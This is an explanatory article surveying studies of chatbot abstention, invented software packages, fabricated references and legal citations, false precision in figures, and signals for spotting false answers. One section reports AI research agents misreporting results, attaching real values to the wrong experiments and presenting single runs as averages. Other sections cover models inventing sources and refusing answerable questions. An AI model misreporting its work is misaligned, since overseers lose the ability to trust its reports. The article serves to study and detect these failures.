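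These results are also relevant to real but obscure subjects, because across models and question types, abstention on invented names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.76) than on common ones (0.32). None of the models tested is a current flagship. Jung and Gonen also note that chatbots with web search often do better, probably because a search for an invented name finds nothing.

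### Missing information

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 data sets and covers more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Recall was nearly perfect for some models on a set of questions about things nobody knows, and close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. GPT-4o averaged 69%.

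Kirichenko and colleagues have stronger evidence about reasoning, because they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training cut recall from 66% to 46% for a version of Llama 3.3 and from 71% to 43% for a version of Qwen2.5. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 78% to 81% for the Llama model and from 75% to 80% for the Qwen model.

The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and they expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers, which would be another case of scoring that favours guessing. Instructions describing when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for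 newer ones.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition-style math problems that had been made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key quantity or the question itself. The researchers told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models abstained correctly on only 17% to 54% of the problems.

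The models sometimes failed by inventing the missing information. In a problem about buying an appliance through a television advertisement, one model made up a $9.99 shipping charge and used it to calculate an answer. At other times, a model kept returning to the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit, even after noting that information was missing.

To test whether the models had detected the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have run out of tokens, it correctly answered "I don't know" at one of these interruptions. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many of the explanations were correct. But this request reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so the explanations are weak evidence that the models had noticed the flaw on their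 own.

A separate check avoids this weakness. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems using the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, it was more than 80% accurate for most models. The activity therefore contained information about the flaw in the problem, but that information often didn't determine the answer. When the researchers used the classifier to detect likely flaws and prompt the model to abstain, correct abstention rose to 61–78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

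### Training a model to decline

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that giving a model partial credit for "I don't know" can teach it to abstain every time, rather than only when it is unsure, as intended. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c points for abstaining. When c was 0.4, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained by a standard method, ended up declining every training problem.

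The cause is that reinforcement learning relies on differences in score between a model's attempts at a problem. Once nearly every attempt is "I don't know", there is almost nothing to compare, and the adjustments shrink towards zero. Arora's team therefore changed the quantity that training maximises to

(1 − c) × ln(chance of a right answer) + c × ln(1 − chance of a wrong answer)

Suppose c is 0.4, the model never answers wrongly, and its chance of answering correctly falls from 10% to 1% because it abstains more. Its average score under the simple scheme drops only from 0.46 to 0.41, but the new quantity drops from −1.38 to −2.76, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems.

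They trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics, using five instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must have declined at least 73% of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

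The researchers then tested the model on *AbstentionBench*, which contains many kinds of question absent from its training. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). The model's average F1 score rose from 0.472 with one of the bolder instructions to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.590.

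That gain is less impressive than it looks. About 45% of the questions in Arora and colleagues' sample were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the pooled questions. That figure is only roughly comparable with the published scores, which are averages over data sets. They also counted abstentions differently for the two models. They looked for an exact "I don't know" from their own model but used another model to judge the ordinary model's replies. The AIME result is better evidence that the method works.

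### Software packages that were never published

Programmers download packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. A request to use a package that nobody has published can't be met. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests, some of them for such packages, and gave them to 17 openly available models. The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name.

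One request asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist, and 16 of the 17 models made something up. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Such answers can break code, and they also create a security risk, because an attacker can publish a harmful package under a name that models tend to accept or invent.

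The models did much better when a name looked wrong. They invented uses for fictional npm packages 94% of the time but accepted misspelled names of real packages only 14% of the time. The rate for fictional packages was lower in other languages, at 87% for Rust, 63% for Python and 33% for Java. The Java rate was little more than twice the rate for misspelled names.

Larger models hallucinated less on impossible requests, especially those that broke a mathematical or logical limit. For these, the hallucination rate fell from 84% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those with at least 80 billion. For requests involving packages and features that didn't exist, it fell from 88% to 61%. A model can learn from many textbooks that a task is impossible, but few texts state that a particular package doesn't exist.

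Differences between requests accounted for more of the variation in results (34%) than differences between models did (15%). Thirty-three requests misled at least 16 of the 17 models. A programmer who asks a second chatbot about a fictional package may therefore get another made-up answer, which doesn't confirm that the package exists.

The wording of a request may also matter. Requests for an example for "internal docs" led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests that began "I'm learning". Dasu and colleagues put the likely size of that gap at 8 to 34 percentage points. But each request appeared in only one wording, so differences in what was asked could explain part of the gap.

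### When the reader shares the mistake

The main limit of this cue is that an ordinary reader has to suspect that a question has no answer before using it, whereas the researchers in these tests already knew. Someone who asks when the Ostrey Mills library opened presumably believes that the library existed, and an exact date will seem to confirm it.

According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), about a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, rest on a false assumption. The models' confidence in their answers barely separated these questions from sound ones, with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.58, close to chance. Asking the models directly about the assumption didn't help much either. One model gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the faulty ones 0.84.

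Models are especially likely to accept a false assumption when it helps them reach an answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) finds that models adopt unsupported premises they can use this way, but not equally unsupported ones they can't. When a model does correct a false assumption, a reader may miss the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models mix corrections with agreement, and that they object less to a false statement attributed to a textbook than to one attributed to a friend.

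One way for the reader to examine the question is to ask who could have recorded the fact, and why. A newspaper or the council minutes might give the day a library opened, but somebody would have had to stand at the door and count to know the number of visitors before noon. Asking this also reveals many statistics that nobody could have collected.

It also helps to state the question's assumptions separately. "Why did the library close in 1954?" assumes that the library existed, that it closed, and that it did so in 1954, and the reader may have evidence for only one of these. If the name of a person, package or event came from an earlier chatbot answer, the first thing to check is whether that person, package or event exists. If two people, such as two dog owners, could ask a question in the same words but need different answers, the question leaves out information needed to answer it.

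### Refusing questions that have answers

A model that declined every question would never invent an answer but would be useless. Most of the models in these tests were far from that extreme. Dasu and colleagues paired their impossible requests with 91 solvable ones, and only 1 of the 1,547 replies to the solvable ones was a wrongful refusal. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises and refused just one of 150 answerable questions. In *AbstentionBench*, precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, was close to 100% for most models on most of the data sets.

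Caution has drawbacks. The three small models that abstained most often on Jung and Gonen's invented names also tended to decline more questions about common, real things, so their good result may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking premises badly makes models worse at ordinary questions.

Refusals can also be less precise in everyday use than in a test, because tests contain so many unanswerable questions. Suppose a model declines 66% of unanswerable questions and 2% of answerable ones. In a test with 100 of each, 66 of its 68 refusals (97%) are appropriate. If only 50 of a user's 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the model declines 33 of those and 19 of the other 950, so more than a third of its refusals are to answerable questions.

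## Figures and references that no source could support

A question can have a true answer that nobody could supply as exactly as a chatbot states it. Without searching for a source, a reader can often judge whether one could exist by asking three questions about the figure:

- Could anyone have measured it? If a chatbot states that Shakespeare spoke 214,306,118 words in his lifetime, nobody counted them, and no surviving record would let a historian work out the number.
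- Could they have measured it this finely? A survey could ask 400 residents of Ostrey Mills how long they take to get to work. If their answers typically differ from the average by 15 minutes, the average is uncertain by about a minute and a half in either direction. A figure of 23.417 minutes implies accuracy to a fraction of a second.
- Would anyone have published it? The owner of the town's bakery may know last year's profit to the cent, but small private businesses in the United States rarely publish their accounts, so a model is unlikely to have read the figure.

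If nobody could have measured an exact figure, no source can support it. Doubt that a figure was ever published is weaker evidence against it, because a lawsuit or a newspaper interview could have put a bakery's profit on record. Models also don't invent every unsupported figure they give. People publish guesses with decimals too, and a model may repeat one accurately.

### How many digits a figure can support

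The significant digits of a figure are the ones that carry information about its size. Suppose someone paces out a field and counts 83 paces by 61, at about 0.75 metres per pace. A calculator gives the area as 2,847.9375 square metres. If the pace length could be off by 5%, the area could be anywhere from about 2,570 to 3,140 square metres. The pacing therefore supports "about 2,800 square metres", and the other digits come only from the multiplication.

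Opinion polls have a similar limit, which depends on how many people answer. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. If a poll of 1,000 people puts support for a policy at 47.36%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 45% or 50%. The decimals tell the reader nothing about the population. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, cutting it to 0.1 points would take about 960,000 people, and cutting it to 0.01 points about 96 million. Real polls also have errors that the formula leaves out, such as differences between people who answer and people who don't. A chatbot's own range is no substitute for this calculation, since models' intervals are often too narrow.

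Simple arithmetic can show that some figures are impossible. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a check for averages of whole numbers (GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"). Suppose a chatbot describes a study in which 20 people gave a service whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, and reports an average of 3.47. For the average to round to 3.47, the ratings would have to total between 69.3 and 69.5, but there is no whole number in that range. The closest possible averages are 3.45, from a total of 69, and 3.50, from a total of 70.

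*GRIM*, scrutiny's guide to a software version of the test, explains that the test also works on percentages. For example, a claim that 34% of 12 patients improved must be wrong, since 4 of 12 is 33% and 5 of 12 is 42%.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a figure is real. With 20 ratings, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a made-up average would pass about one time in five. With 100 ratings or more, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can't detect anything. Even a study of 20 people could reach 100 ratings, if each person answered five questions and the study averaged all the answers.

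Failing the test doesn't show that a chatbot produced the numbers. Brown and Heathers applied it to psychology articles written before chatbots arrived. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several.

### Exact figures from honest arithmetic

A language model can also give a falsely precise figure without inventing anything. Suppose a guidebook says two towns are about 100 miles apart, and a chatbot gives the distance as 160.934 kilometres. The conversion is correct, but if "about 100 miles" covers anything from 95 to 105 miles, the distance is between 153 and 169 kilometres. A better answer is "about 160 kilometres".

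Division can also create false precision. If a museum reports about 50,000 visitors a year, a chatbot may turn that into 137 a day. The annual figure comes from a real source, but nobody counted 137 people on a typical day.

A reader can sometimes recognise false precision by reversing the calculation. A distance of 160.934 kilometres converts back to 100 miles, and 137 visitors a day comes to 50,005 a year. A round or nearly round result suggests that the exact figure was calculated from an estimate.

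### Why references are easy to fabricate

Asking a chatbot for its source may not show whether a figure is real, because a model can invent the source too. A reference to a journal article lists the authors, title, journal, volume, page numbers and year in a fixed format. It often includes a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that begins with "10." and a number for the publisher. According to *GhostCite* (2026), models fill this template with likely terms from the field, such as a well-known author's name or a leading conference, so the result looks like a real reference.

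*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with a nonexistent article about avatars in virtual environments. It names a real journal and gives volume 32, issue 12, pages 5600–5612 and the year 2021, along with a fabricated DOI and web address. A model can produce a suitable volume number without information about any article, because many journals publish one volume a year and the model can learn that pattern.

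Published papers provide some evidence that models favour likely names. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied references whose titles match no known work. When the names on these references matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than researchers listed on comparable real references.

Legal citations are just as uniform. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks fabricated material in court cases, told AFP that a model can easily "follow a template and generate fake ones" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

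### Invented references in models' answers

Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that ChatGPT fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues report that in experiments from 2023 to 2025, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they gave. Rates for newer models also vary widely, depending on the task and whether the models can search.

The broadest recent test of models without search comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, with a DOI or an identifier from PubMed, an index of medical papers. They then searched for each title in four databases. Of the 24,518 responses,

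- 55.4% had a title that matched no paper in the databases, which the researchers counted as fabricated
- 30.9% named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it
- 12.0% named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it
- 1.7% declined to supply a reference.

Only 14.9% of the responses were correct in every field the researchers checked. The five models first released in 2026 did better: 35.3% of their responses were fabricated and 31.8% were fully correct. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

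Finding a real paper and describing it correctly turned out to be separate abilities.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those papers | Correct in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Across all 26 models, references to real papers with working identifiers had the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right authors only 51.7% of the time. Usually the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented, likely because other papers often cite a work by its first author and year, so those details appear in the training text more often than the full author list. This could also partly explain why models make errors about works that many bibliographies list, which the theory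 of one-off facts gives no reason to expect. A model may have seen a title often but its co-authors or DOI only rarely.

These rates don't describe everyday use, because the models had no web search and the request pushed them to fill in every field. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fabricated one that had been published, so the model had no original paper to recall, although real papers might have suited the passage.

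A model that rarely invents papers can still make errors in most of its references. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 physics references from mid-2025 ChatGPT and Gemini models. It found that 22 (3%) were fabricated, 408 (64%) described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 211 (33%) were fully correct. The first author was the detail most often wrong, unlike in the biomedical test.

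The best models now almost never invent citations to Thai law. *NitiBench+* (November 2026) tested 33 models on the subject. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of law and invented none, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The 33 models together produced 19,815 hallucinated citations, mostly from weaker models. Of these, 16,209 named a law that doesn't exist and 3,606 named a real law but a section it doesn't have. These models are newer than most of those in the biomedical test, and the task is probably also easier, because a country has a limited number of laws, which legal texts cite repeatedly, whereas biomedicine has millions of papers. The count also covers only whether the cited sections exist, so some of the real ones may be wrong for the question.

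Access to sources reduces invented references but doesn't always eliminate them. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a list of papers that the researchers supplied, and no model averaged more than 1.2% of citations from outside the list. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses cited by ten models that could search the open web. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long reports after many searches.

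A dead link alone is weak evidence that a model invented the address. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of the addresses failed, but about two thirds of those had an archived copy, so the pages had once existed. Rao and colleagues' method would also count a real page as hallucinated if the archive had never saved it, although they describe their hallucination rates as conservative.

### Invented references in published papers

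Topaz's team also audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references, in a study *The Lancet* published in May 2026. About 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one, compared with 1 in 458 from 2025 and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). HealthDay reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references. That is about 1 reference in 24,000. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

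Zhao and colleagues reached a far higher estimate. They examined 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. They measured how far the share of references with untraceable titles had risen above its level before chatbots became common, without deciding which individual references were fake. They estimate that papers from 2025 in these four collections contain 146,932 hallucinated references. Their data ended in August, so the figure assumes that the trend continued for the rest of the year.

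Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central alone gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025. That is twice as many in one month as Topaz's audit identified in about three years. Differences in method explain at least some of the gap. An audit that judges references one by one can leave out doubtful cases, while Zhao and colleagues' method would also count any rise in untraceable titles that had another cause. Both studies found a steep increase from mid-2024, so the trend is better established than either total.

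Zhao and colleagues also found that most affected papers contain only a few untraceable references among many real ones. Peer review removed few of these references. When the researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

Smaller studies of conferences, in which people checked references individually, found the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference at three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that hallucinated references at SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

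The computing-education study also shows that a failed search can be misleading. The researchers checked 464 suspicious-looking references by hand and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated. Their standard was strict, so some of the rest may also have been invented, but others may contain the kind of bibliographic errors people made long before chatbots.

### Invented citations in court

In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Drawing on Charlotin's public database, Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated.

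The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated that it contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. A separate British tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases later that month, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

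These are counts of cases, not of fake citations, and nobody knows how many filings contain no fakes, so we can't use them to calculate an error rate. They are also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many hallucinations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. Part of the growth may reflect judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully.

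### Real sources that do not support the claim

A reference can also fail when every detail in it is correct. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) distinguishes between nonexistent works, references that mix real and invented details, and real works that don't support the statements citing them. Searching for the title can expose a nonexistent work, but only reading the source can show whether it supports the claim.

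Suppose a chatbot says that rural libraries lend 31.7 books per resident a year and cites a real survey of rural libraries that measured only opening hours. The survey doesn't support the figure, but a reader who finds the survey online may not check whether it contains the figure, especially since even irrelevant citations can slightly raise trust.

In May 2026, a Louisiana judge found that a lawyer who had used Claude had submitted a brief with seven quotations from earlier rulings that either did not appear in those rulings or misrepresented them, according to the Straits Times. Anthropic warns users in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* that Claude can display quotations that look authoritative but are "not grounded in fact".

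Most counts of fabricated references leave such errors out. Topaz and colleagues, for example, didn't check whether the real papers that models named supported the passages. The court database does include these errors. When it held about 1,800 cases, roughly 1,500 involved fabricated case law, 750 misrepresented rulings and 500 false quotations, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). The categories overlap, and the counts can't show which error is most common in filings, because opposing lawyers can discover a nonexistent case more easily than a distorted one.

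### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Numbers can have the same problem as references. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers by AI agents, which are models that can run code and carry out long tasks. The papers came from an existing benchmark in which nine agents each tried to write follow-up papers on 15 open research problems. Another model judged the 135 papers, and only 21 passed its integrity check.

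The judge's reasons suggested careless reporting more often than cheating. One paper described 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. The judge found that the method description didn't match the code in 52% of the checks on that point, and found results written directly into the code in only 1% of the relevant checks.

To see where the numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers, using the files the agents had saved.

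| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the result the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists, but belongs to another experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | No saved result supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported claims, 47 (89%) were real values attached to the wrong result. The researchers had deliberately oversampled claims that their software could verify. After adjusting for this, they estimate the share at 81%.

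In one paper, an agent reported 0.045 as the error of its method, but in its files that number was a standard deviation from a different experiment. In another paper, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Some agents reported the result of a single run as the average of several.

None of the three questions about a figure would expose these errors, because someone could have measured each quantity to that many digits, and an agent running the experiments would normally report the result.

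Automatically checking whether a value appears somewhere in an agent's files doesn't expose most unsupported claims either. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this, the check accepted 87% of the unsupported claims in one sample and 95% in the other, because the files contain so many numbers that chance matches are common. They also altered the final digits of reported values to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

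Their own checker also considers what each number describes. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on each matching value in the files:

score = shared words / (√(distinct words in both) × √(words in the paper's context))

If the paper's context has five relevant words, the label has four, and they share three, there are six distinct words and the score is 3/(√6 × √5), or about 0.55. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different values, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the original number only if that number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than those of all ten altered values.

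For example, one paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the agent's files contained 0.87487 under a label for the same kind of entropy. The claim scored 0.38, so the checker certified it. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 values, but the best match was a configuration setting. That claim scored 0.11, just too low for the checker to certify it.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers that were claims, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. It wrongly certified 7 of the 53 unsupported claims. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised almost all the traceable claims but wrongly accepted 19 of the unsupported ones. The two methods worked best together. Of 129 claims that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

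The checker's failure to certify a claim means much less, and treating every uncertified number as false would have been wrong more often than right. Of the 126 claims it did not certify, 80 were traceable. After adjusting for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated that 72% of uncertified claims were traceable in their first sample and 57% in a second sample kept separate for confirmation. Often the right value was in the files, but the sentence reported several numbers, which diluted the match, or a less relevant entry scored higher.

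Even the six values that the researchers couldn't find may not have been made up. Some came from earlier publications, and an agent may have calculated others without saving the result.

The study covers one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences. Two members of the research team labelled the claims, and they agreed on 93.8% of the 48 that both labelled. The four-in-five figure also applies to agents that had real results to misreport. A chatbot answering from memory has no such results, so we can't use the study to estimate how many of a chatbot's unsupported figures are real numbers in the wrong place.

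## How well the cues separate false answers from true ones

A cue can miss a false claim or flag a true one. For example, checking whether anyone could have measured a figure won't catch a real number attached to the wrong result. To work out how likely a flagged claim is to be false, a reader needs the cue's hit rate (the share of false claims it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of true claims it flags) and the base rate (the share of all claims that are false).

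Suppose that unusually fine detail appears in 80% of a chatbot's false claims and 40% of its true ones. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 claims at three base rates.

| False claims per 1,000 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Chance that a flagged claim is false | Chance that an unflagged claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 380 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 160 | 320 | 33% | 7.7% |
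| 500 | 400 | 200 | 67% | 25% |

Odds give the same results more quickly. The cue is twice as common in false claims as in true ones, so seeing it doubles the odds that a claim is false. A base rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 2 to 4, or one chance in three. The cue is missing from 20% of false claims and 60% of true ones, so its absence cuts the original odds to a third of their value.

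The same cue is more useful on obscure subjects, where more of a model's claims are false. About one in ten flagged claims would be false if 5% of all claims were false, compared with one in three if 20% were. The cue probably also raises fewer false alarms on obscure subjects. A model that has learned a famous person's dates from thousands of pages will often give exact details that are true, and the cue will flag them anyway. This should happen less with a small-town library, because the model has had little chance to learn exact details about it. If the false-alarm rate fell from 40% to 20% on such subjects, the cue would quadruple the odds that a claim is false instead of doubling them.

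How useful exactness is as a cue also depends on the question. When a user asks for an exact date, nearly every answer contains one, so exactness alone doesn't separate true answers from false ones. The reader has to consider whether the model is likely to have learned that date.

### Error rates of current models

The best source for recent base rates is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

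The main result is a net score from −100 to 100, which rises with correct answers, falls with incorrect ones and ignores abstentions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, not what share of its answers are false.

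The difference is large for the leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
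|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Incorrect | 22 | 5 |
| Partial or not attempted | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 24% | 7% |

*Figures for the highest-scoring setting of each model, rounded.*

The last row gives the base rate a reader needs. Fable's hallucination rate was 69%, but about three quarters of the answers it committed to were right. With the invented cue, a flagged answer to this kind of question would have about a 39% chance of being false if it came from Fable and 13% if it came from Carbon.

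A model with a low hallucination rate isn't necessarily useful, either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that presumably declined most of the questions.

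Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. When Artificial Analysis introduced the first version in 2025, the best model had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on that version.

These error rates probably overstate how often models get everyday questions wrong, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models could already answer. They are a better guide to errors on specialised questions. They also measure recall from memory, so they don't measure how often a chatbot errs when it searches the web.

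### How well models can recognise their own errors

A model could become more reliable by learning more facts or by getting better at recognising which facts it lacks. In their 2026 paper on metacognition (a model's awareness of its own uncertainty), Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from learning more facts. They suspect it is inherently harder for models to recognise what they don't know, because they may lack the information to tell their errors from their correct answers.

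One review examined how well a model's internal confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, the AUC is usually between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. The AUC for GPT-4o-mini was only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain many obscure facts. For comparison, a hypothetical cue with an 80% hit rate and a 40% false-alarm rate would have an AUC of 0.70.

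Yona's team simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. If the model withholds low-confidence answers to bring its error rate down to 5%, it withholds 92% of its wrong answers but also 52% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep about 360 of the 750 right ones and 19 of the 250 wrong ones. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers to reach the same error rate, and it would need an AUC of at least 0.95 to withhold less than 5% of them.

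Even if a model's wording matched its internal confidence perfectly, the wording couldn't separate true answers from false ones any better than the confidence does. Readers can sometimes judge an answer more accurately by using information from outside the model, such as whether anyone could have recorded the fact.

The AA-Omniscience results support part of the argument. Fable answers more questions correctly than any other model tested, yet it gives a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon fits the argument less well. It gets 7% of the questions it answers wrong, compared with 24% for Fable, but its accuracy is only 9 points lower. The simulation would predict a much larger drop in accuracy. But these are different models, and Carbon may be declining to answer many questions that it would have got right and Fable would not.

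Other researchers think that models represent the truth internally and that better tools could read it. Yona and colleagues accept that this research is worthwhile, but they doubt that models represent the truth about every obscure fact.

### Tests of signals in the answer

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested visible signals. They asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions. Half were answerable, including 20 about true but unlikely facts, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The other half were unanswerable because they concerned invented people, papers or events, or things nobody could know.

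| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence the model reports when asked | 0.28–0.36 |
| Length of the answer | 0.63 |
| Best result from text features, alone or combined | no higher than 0.70 |
| Entropy of the model's word probabilities | 0.757 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the models tended to report more confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers. They were most confident about plausible inventions, such as a made-up syndrome. That result may not extend beyond small models and questions designed to provoke fabrication. Goren and colleagues, for example, found stated confidence useful for deciding which claims to make vaguer.

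Answer length separated false answers from true ones slightly better than chance, because fabrications tended to be longer. Mason and Anand call hedging phrases a weak signal but give no separate figure for them. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

The researchers also measured how many errors each signal would help a checker find. Before any checking, 75.8% of the 800 responses were acceptable, which leaves about 194 errors. A checker who could examine only 240 responses would find about 58 of those errors by choosing at random, about 94 by choosing by length, and about 115 by choosing by entropy. Even length, a crude cue that anyone can see, would therefore help, though a checker using it would still miss about half of the errors.

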